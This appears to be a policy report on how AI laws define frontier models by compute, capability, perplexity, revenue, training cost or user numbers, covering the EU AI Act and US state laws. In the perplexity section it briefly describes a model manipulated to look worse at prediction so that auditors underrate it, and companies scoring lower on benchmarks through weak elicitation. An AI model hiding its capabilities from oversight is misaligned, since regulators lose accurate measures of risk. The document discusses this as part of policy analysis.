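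Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of danger with less compute than the threshold, while larger budgets and cheaper chips put more models above it. Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models of the day has to rise as those models use more compute, but one meant to cover every model that could help someone kill 50 people has to fall, because such a model takes less compute to train every year.

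The AI Act is closer to the first aim because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The state laws define catastrophic risk in fixed numbers of casualties and dollars, which fits the second aim better. Yet most public pressure in both places is to keep thresholds high. One argument for high thresholds, even under the state definition, is that society may learn to defend itself against capabilities that have become common. But nobody can assume it will learn to do so against biological weapons.

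### Evidence from OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pre-training loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that predicted every piece correctly with certainty would score zero.

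*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

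The curve cannot show how much of this came from efficiency. With an efficiency factor included, the earlier formula becomes:

L = L₀ + A · (k · C)^(−α)

Loss depends only on the product of efficiency (k) and compute (C), so doubling either has the same effect. OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, so an outsider would also need each model's training compute to separate the two causes. The formula does suggest that something changed early in 2026, because the fall in loss should have slowed if efficiency and compute had kept growing at steady rates.

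In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests the undramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of research at once and caught up on compute. gw presents this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim to know that it is true. The change may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

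If bigger training runs produced most of the improvement in the new models, those models are further above the thresholds than their predecessors, and compute has tracked progress well. But a threshold that officials review once a year could go out of date between reviews if efficiency gains produced most of the improvement.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training, which Kaplan gives as a drawback of using it as a limit. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later training and the move to reasoning models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models with equal pre-training loss, scores on an index of general capability rose about 52% as fast as they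 did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

Both the EU and California include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in their compute totals, but they weigh every operation equally. If a given amount of computation improves a model more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, two models with the same total can differ widely in ability.

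### Compute spent on answering

Running a trained model is called inference, and a user can often get better results by using more computation for it. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which the user or a program picks the best. Ansari compared the EU threshold, Biden's order and the British code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute.

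Answering questions can take a lot of compute. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates, so a plain answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14. If the model instead makes 100 attempts and reasons for 100,000 tokens in each, the answer takes 2 × 10^18 operations, ten thousand times as many. A million such answers would take 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold, but none of that compute would count toward it unless the provider used the answers for training.

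Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, and the reduction surely varies by task. Repeated attempts help most when the results are easy to check, such as whether a program breaks into a test server. They help less when each check requires a laboratory experiment.

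The compute required does little to stop a single determined user. Eight H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed could produce the 100 attempts above in about 45 minutes.

A law could regulate inference directly, for example by requiring companies that host models to monitor how people use them. Ansari assessed twenty such mechanisms and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and platforms lose much of their control when users download the weights.

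### Shortcuts and specialised models

Some developers can also start from a model that somebody has already trained. Besides distillation, the Center for Data Innovation lists three techniques that pass on a large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost:

- **Quantisation** stores the weights with fewer bits.
- **Pruning** removes parameters that contribute little.
- **Sparse upcycling** turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts.

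These three techniques are less of a loophole in the EU than they seem, because a provider's compute total includes the operations used to produce any of its own weights that it reuses. Distillation remains the main gap. The other techniques matter more when a company applies them to someone else's model, since few modifications are large enough to make the company a provider.

The same amount of compute can also imply different risks in different kinds of model. Biden's order set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, which implies that its drafters thought a protein model could be dangerous at a size that would be trivial for a chatbot. Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws has a separate biological threshold. A model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have used ten times the compute of the order's biological threshold, but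 only a hundredth of the compute needed to bring it under California's law.

### Compute as a first filter

Researchers have argued about these weaknesses since at least 2024, when Sara Hooker took the most critical position. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and can change direction, so a larger model is not always riskier. In a paper the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted many of the limits but defended a narrower use of compute. They argued that it should identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, but should not by itself decide what safety measures a developer must take.

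The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by experts whom Governor Newsom brought together after vetoing SB 1047, took a similar view in June 2025. It treated training compute as a first filter that takes little effort to apply and is best combined with other measures, and it said officials should be able to update any threshold. Ansari, who is otherwise critical, also concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens after training.

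This reply is convincing only if a later step corrects the filter's mistakes. The EU has such a step, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below 10^25. In the state laws, compute determines whether a foundation model is covered, however weak or dangerous it is. The states narrow the group further with a revenue test, but revenue does not measure danger either. The filter argument therefore supports the EU's use of compute better than California's, even though the report was written for California.

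A compute threshold low enough to miss few risky models will also catch many that pose little risk. A low threshold therefore makes more sense when the next step in the review is cheap and accurate. It is harder to justify when every company above the line immediately takes on costly duties, as in the EU, where the duties apply until the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

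### How the thresholds can change

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the EU threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under powers the legislators have given it. The European Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Reasons for a change listed in the article include better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and the threshold is meant to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms alone would be a reason to lower the threshold, but keeping it in line with the state of the art favours raising it while leading developers keep training larger models.

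California's procedure is slower because, in its annual review, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider simplicity, early certainty and outside verification, along with thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. New York and Illinois have also written 10^26 into their statutes, so if California changed its threshold, the three states' thresholds would no longer match unless the others made the same change.

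The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the definition written by CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under agreements with developers. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The updates would keep the definition current, but developers would be less certain before training whether it would cover their models.

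### The dispute over 10^25

Bertuzzi reported on 9 April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, and described the threshold as based on technology from two and a half years earlier. The Commission had not committed to a change by then. The threshold was still 10^25 in October, when Rijo described the law.

The Commission has reasons to raise the threshold, since its small evaluation staff has to deal with every provider above it and a model at 10^25 is no longer near the frontier. But according to the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, raising it to 10^26 would probably free Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, from the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission would also have to find dangerous models between the two thresholds and designate them one by one, without the notifications it now receives. An intermediate threshold such as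 3 × 10^25 would reduce both problems, though companies would then have to expect further changes.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses the same threshold, classifying models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

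Twelve developers worldwide had reached 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, nowhere near most of Silicon Valley. Sacks's warning is more plausible because he said "eventually." A well-funded startup can already afford a training run that costs about $14 million, and the cost will fall. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

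Safety advocates criticized the Anthropic draft for different reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The draft would also override the three state laws on frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

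The draft shows that a lower threshold does not always make a law stricter. A developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the state laws but would come under federal rules. For a developer at 2 × 10^26, federal duties that the draft's critics consider too weak would replace the state ones.

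## Thresholds based on what a model can do

Under a capability threshold, the law covers a model based on what it can do rather than how much compute was used to train it. For example, the law might cover a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network without human direction. These abilities are the reason for regulating models, but someone has to test for them, whereas a company can calculate training compute from its plans and bills.

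### The parts of a capability threshold

A capability threshold that officials could enforce has five parts:

- a named ability
- a test for it
- a rule on how hard the testers must try to draw the ability out, which researchers call elicitation
- a pass mark
- a person or body to run the test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons. Novices try to complete a simulation of the main steps with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

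Suppose a law covered any model that at least doubled novices' success rate. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 18 of another 100 succeed with it, the law does not apply. If the testers then switch off the model's refusals and teach the novices to write better prompts, 24 might succeed, and the law would cover the same model. The results are also imprecise, because with groups of this size a gap of at least 8 would appear about one time in ten even if the model made no difference.

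The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* raised the elicitation problem in 2024, after Britain's AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model, apparently with very limited access. Users may find dangerous abilities that such an evaluator missed, because they have much more time and can apply techniques that researchers discover later. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A law that specified only the test and the passing score would treat both kinds of access as equally good.

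The grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses "evaluation" to mean the whole testing process, including the test conditions and the grading, so two companies that ask their models the same questions may still have run different evaluations. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy also warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role governments and companies expected of them.

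### Judging a model before it exists

A capability threshold tracks risk more closely than a compute threshold because it can distinguish between two models trained with the same amount of compute. It would cover a small model that is good at designing toxins and exclude a huge one that only forecasts the weather. It also remains relevant as algorithms improve, since a model that can hack into a power station is equally worrying whether its training took 10^26 operations or 10^24.

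The main weakness of a capability threshold is timing, because an authority that wants to hear about a training run before it starts has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a broader measure, such as overall standing across many benchmarks, and derive the score from that. The researchers checked the methods by backtesting, which means predicting results that were already known.

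Such methods need a series of earlier scores to extrapolate from. Coding benchmarks have one, but a new test of how much a model helps with pathogens may not, and an ability that appears suddenly would break the trend. The forecast would also be made by the company, which wants to avoid being covered by the law.

According to Recital 111 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. New tools can also add abilities months later, so a capability threshold needs repeated tests.

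### High-impact capabilities

The EU already has a capability threshold in legal form. Article 51(1)(a) puts a general-purpose model in the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act calls for evaluating them with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". As a shortcut, it presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

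The definition lacks most of the five parts. It doesn't specify which abilities matter, so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if it matches the best at cyberattacks but is mediocre at everything else. It also doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or whether unreleased models count. Mowshowitz notes that the record OpenAI published in November 2026 includes an internal model that is ahead of the company's newest release. If models had to match internal ones to qualify, few models on the market would.

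The European Commission can fill these gaps with delegated acts that specify benchmarks and indicators. Until it does, only two things trigger notification under its guidelines: crossing the compute threshold, and modifying a model with high-impact capabilities heavily enough to become its provider.

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and finds that it matches the best models in the world. According to the guidelines, the model enters the stricter tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the company must assess and reduce the model's risks. Oddly, on the Commission's reading, the company does not have to tell anyone, because neither trigger applies.

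### Whether a model can leave the category

According to the guidelines, the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve. The Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), likewise refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". A model can stop being systemically risky in law because its rivals have improved, even though its own risks and uses have not changed.

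Suppose a provider releases a model in early 2027 that matches the most advanced models of the time and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. By 2029, a dozen rival models are far more capable, so under the definition alone the 2027 model no longer belongs to the category.

The procedure makes it harder for a model to leave the systemic-risk category. The model's compute total has not fallen, so the presumption still applies. A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at that time. The guidelines describe no way for the provider to contest it two years later on the grounds that rivals have progressed. But a second company that trains an equally capable model in 2029, with the same compute, can make that argument in its own notification. The first provider could therefore still have duties that the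 second avoids.

Old models could arguably be exempted from reporting requirements, since attackers who can use stronger models have little need for them. But if the stronger models have good safeguards and an old one does not, attackers would choose the old one.

A stall in progress would have the opposite effect. If the best models stayed at one level for two years while thirty developers caught up, all thirty would match the most advanced models, and the category would grow even though no model could do anything new. The standard would in effect be fixed. It would also be harder to apply. Hacker and colleagues point out that during a plateau it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. A dozen models might differ by less than the error in the tests.

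### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also place a model in the stricter tier by decision, under Article 51(1)(b), if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The EU AI Act lists the criteria in Annex XIII:

1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the data set
3. training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
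4. the types of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences
5. results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
6. its impact on the internal market through its reach among businesses
7. the number of registered end users

The first three criteria measure what went into a model, so a model that became dangerous with little compute would not stand out on them. The fourth and fifth are more useful for finding such a model. The last two do not measure ability, but they matter because the Commission can base a designation on impact instead. In its 2024 answers, the Commission says a model behind the state of the art might still pose systemic risk through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (software around a model that helps it plan and use tools).

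The annex does not weight the criteria, and only one of them has a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", according to the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The Commission can therefore deal with unforeseen models, but the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations cannot calculate whether the model will be designated.

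The Commission can start the designation process on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The provider's extra duties begin when it learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Progress by rivals would seem to qualify as a new reason, which would give providers of designated models a clearer way to end their extra duties than providers of models that crossed the compute threshold.

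A different kind of designation applies when a provider should have notified the Commission but did not. The provider's duties then date back to when the model acquired high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can fine the provider.

### The argument over ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. A user gives ESM3 part of a chain, part of a structure or some keywords about function, and the model fills in what is missing. Scientists can use it to design vaccines and treatments. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that it could also help someone design a biological weapon, and that the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk.

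The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. Small improvements at several steps can add up. If an attacker has to succeed at every step and the chances are independent, the overall chance of success is

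P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Raising four of these chances from 20% to 30% makes success about five times as likely. However, the paper's ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, not laboratory measurements. The paper also cites researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

The legal argument first requires ESM3 to be a general-purpose model. The paper points out that even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, above the one billion mentioned in recital 98. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structure, find a sequence that fits a given structure, label functions and refine designs, but the Act does not specify whether a "wide range of distinct tasks" may all come from one field. The argument then relies on Annex XIII, which explicitly mentions biological sequences.

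The objections mostly concern the first step. ESM3 does not generate language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's indicative criterion, whatever its size. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" among their examples of narrow models. The paper accepts that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The guidelines are slightly more flexible than the paper suggests, because a model that does not meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose in exceptional cases.

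The mention of biological sequences is the best evidence that lawmakers wanted to reach models like this one, but it isn't conclusive, because it could refer to general-purpose chatbots that can also read DNA. If versatility within one field were enough to make a model general-purpose, a weather model might also qualify, even though weather models aren't considered dangerous. The generality objection therefore probably succeeds under the current guidelines, however good the safety case is.

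There is also a problem with the numbers. The paper concentrates on the smallest version, because anyone can download it, and gives its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens. The Commission's formula gives a very different result for one pass through that data:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The developer would have had to run the model through the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and would need only two or three passes. If so, the downloadable model likely falls below the 10^23 criterion on compute as well. The version that exceeds it is available only through EvolutionaryScale's service, which has safety filters.

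Annex XIII sets no minimum compute, so this does not rule out designation. But the paper describes restricting access as the typical safeguard, which would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

The paper offers four remedies and favors combining the first two. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 now, or it could revise its guidelines to cover models that are general within one field. Legislators could instead amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, or they could use other laws, such as export controls on dual-use goods. Designation would be quickest, but the provider could challenge it in court by disputing that ESM3 is general-purpose, which is the weakest part of the case for designation. Amending the Act would take longer but fit the problem better, since the concern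 about ESM3 is its danger rather than its generality.

### Benchmarks and company risk tiers

According to Recital 111, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Individual benchmarks tend not to stay predictive for long. When the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer rank them. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete.

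One response is to combine many benchmarks into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial guide to one such index, explains that it uses item response theory, a method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common version of the theory, a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a controls how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model five units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3% and one seven units above it scores 99.9%. A few badly worded questions could hide that difference, but a harder benchmark would reveal it, and the index can link the two because some models have taken both.

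An index would suit the AI Act's relative standard. The Commission could treat any model within a set number of points of the highest-scoring model as one of the most advanced. An index would suit the American definitions of catastrophic risk less well, because a model may have a high general score without being able to help make a pathogen.

Developers now want high scores because they attract customers, but a legal threshold would give a company just above it a reason to score lower. The company could do this by testing its model with poor prompts or too little computation, so the rule on elicitation matters more when scores are used in law than when they are used in marketing.

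The risk tiers in companies' safety frameworks match more closely the harms that lawmakers have in mind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments, and some developers have since published frameworks that list the abilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

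A legislature could copy such a tier into law, but it could not simply refer to the company's own version. Each developer words its tiers differently, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. If the law referred to the company's version, the company could postpone its reporting duties by rewriting its framework.

### Perplexity as a legal yardstick

OpenAI's leaders favour perplexity as a shared measure. In a proposal published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki called for developers to promise not to pass common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they could understand and monitor their models better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

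OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

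Developers can forecast perplexity before training, which is a clear advantage over other capability measures. Perplexity also takes account of better algorithms. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking in a personal capacity, considered it much better than compute alone.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 200 with an average of 1.0. The first has a lower average loss but a higher total, 225 against 200, so the second predicts the passage better. An authority could fix this by giving every model the same text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third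 party could prepare such a text fairly easily.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He objected that a limit based on loss would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning.

The figures support this objection. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its o3 scores 149, although their losses are almost identical. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column that relays the data, puts both losses at around 0.90. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

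Larsen and colleagues object that a company could manipulate perplexity to make a model look worse at prediction than it is. Their example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. An auditor would spot that immediately. A subtler version might reduce the probability of certain words to a thousandth of its proper value. Each occurrence would add ln(1000), or about 6.9, to the loss. If those words made up one token in 200, the average loss would rise by about 0.035, more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

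Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover hidden abilities. They still favour a limit on perplexity, though they prefer some other ways of slowing development. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force and then advance very quickly once it ended. Kaplan replies with a related concern, that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

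These last two objections apply mainly to a cap on perplexity. A company that only has to report when its model passes a certain perplexity has much less reason to change how it trains. But if Ivanov's result for open-weight models also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and a reporting rule based only on perplexity would still miss the half that comes after pre-training. The rule would therefore need a second trigger for abilities that a model gains at that stage.

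### A definition maintained by CAISI

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that CAISI write and update the definition of frontier models, so that it could replace a saturated benchmark without waiting for new legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that officials be able to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

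The proposal has two aims that may conflict. The Center wants to base the definition on dangerous abilities, but it also wants the category to stay small, and it praises the AI Act for comparing models with the most advanced ones. If 200 models could help someone make a biological weapon, a definition based on danger would have to include all 200, while one based on the frontier would include only the most advanced. Congress would have to choose between these approaches before CAISI could write anything, because no test can determine how much risk to accept.

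CAISI would also need a way to find the models. It tests models under agreements with developers, so a company without an agreement could train one that passes the threshold without CAISI knowing. The federal framework of June 2026, which already relies on a classified test of cyber abilities, is also voluntary. A rule requiring developers to report training runs above a compute threshold could fill this gap, and CAISI would then decide which models to test. The rule would still miss small specialised models unless the agency could also designate them individually, as the Commission can with general-purpose models under Annex XIII.

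## Thresholds based on company size and number of users

A law can also set thresholds based on the size of the company that made the model, or on the number of people who use the model. California, New York and Illinois already use company size. In those states, a company that qualifies as a frontier developer because of its training compute is "large", and has the full set of duties, only if its revenue is high enough.

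### The $500 million revenue test

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could count as large from its first frontier model, while an independent laboratory with the same staff and model would not. A minority investor's revenue would normally not be included, because such an investor does not usually control the company.

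Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports a concern that companies will restructure to stay below the revenue threshold. The affiliate rule partly addresses this, because moving sales to a sister company doesn't help a company stay below the threshold if the same owner controls both.

A company knows early in January roughly what it earned the year before, so it can tell which tier it is in. But the test reacts slowly to growth. If a frontier developer earns $50 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, it does not count as a large developer until 1 January 2029, even if most Californians are using its model by the summer of 2028.

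The threshold was $100 million until shortly before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It describes the two tiers as a way to put stricter duties on companies with more resources. The figure is therefore a compromise over which companies can afford to comply, and has no obvious connection to how dangerous their models are.

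New York adopted the same figure when it rewrote its RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster, this change reduced the number of developers that count as large. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois definitions as materially identical to those of the other two states.

### Which duties depend on revenue

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
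|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its languages and intended uses | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Tell safety staff about their rights and not punish them for reporting dangers | Every frontier developer |
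| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large ones only |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments with each new model | Large ones only |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large ones only |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Large ones only |

The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek those penalties. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them.

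*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) mistakenly describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers. The statute imposes it on all frontier developers, but only large ones can be fined for failing to report. New York seems to have the same gap between duty and enforcement, since Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* describes the state's enforcement powers as applying to large frontier developers.

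### Tests based on training cost

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used training cost instead of revenue. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the cost condition was a late amendment, made after critics objected that falling prices would bring more and more models above a fixed compute threshold.

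If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the model meets both conditions. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs $97 million and the model falls outside the bill. At $1 an hour, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. A cost condition therefore raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. This limits the number of regulated companies, but it also exempts new models that are as capable as ones the law covered a year earlier.

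Such a test also needs a rule about prices, because a company that owns its chips may pay much less per hour than one that rents them.

The first text of New York's RAISE Act used cost to define both "frontier model" and "large developer." According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a frontier model had to cost more than $100 million in compute, and a large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. A&O Shearman notes that the cost condition was only $5 million for models distilled from larger ones. The total therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because training one ordinary frontier model already cost more than $100 million. A company that made only $6 million distilled models would have needed 17 of them to count as large.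 The text exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

Michigan's H.B. 4668, a Republican-sponsored bill, also relies on training cost. CSIS judged that the bill was not close to final approval, in a comparison that runs to June 2026.

### Counting users

The Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al.) cites it as an example of a threshold based on impact. The AI Act has a weaker version, in which the Commission can consider a model's number of business users, among other factors, when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk.

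A user threshold suits harms that grow with the number of people who rely on a model, such as biased hiring or the simultaneous failure of many banks' AI agents. It is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, for which one user is enough. It also cannot trigger any duty before release, when a model has no outside users.

Users of a model are harder to count than users of a website. If 200 software companies each build a tool on the same model, and each tool has 300,000 users in the EU, the tools have 60 million accounts in total. But many people will use several of the tools, and no company has the data to remove the duplicates. If the developer has published the weights, it may not know that the tools exist. Bommasani and colleagues add that the kind of use matters as well as the amount. A model that helps decide who gets a job or a home can do more damage per user than one that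 writes birthday greetings.

### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who joined the White House science office around the time the paper appeared, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that frontier AI rules should apply to companies because much of the risk does not come from any single model. Rules about the properties of one model would miss a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models, or one that fails to vet its staff and lets in a saboteur. They would also miss a developer with a highly autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge about pathogens and a much weaker model that has it, which could create a serious risk by letting the two work together.

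They compare AI companies with banks. Medicines do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one. A financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure inside the bank, so American regulators supervise many banks as institutions and are stricter with the biggest. AI services are more like financial products, because a safe chatbot can become unsafe when its developer changes the software around it or stops watching for attacks.

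Companies are also easier to identify than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the list of models. A law aimed at models must also define when a model is new, which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend old ones. A law aimed at companies could instead require each one to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capability it has found in anything it trains or runs.

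Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is working at the frontier, because it can spend heavily for years before selling anything.

The proposal avoids the problem of definition less completely than the paper suggests. It counts only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities comparable to a typical human's or better. An accountant would have to decide whether a $300 million robotics project qualified, and a company near the threshold would have a strong incentive to argue that it didn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the related worry that companies would split their spending between subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already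 have tests for common control, and with so few firms at the frontier, it would be easy to spot one trying to evade the rules.

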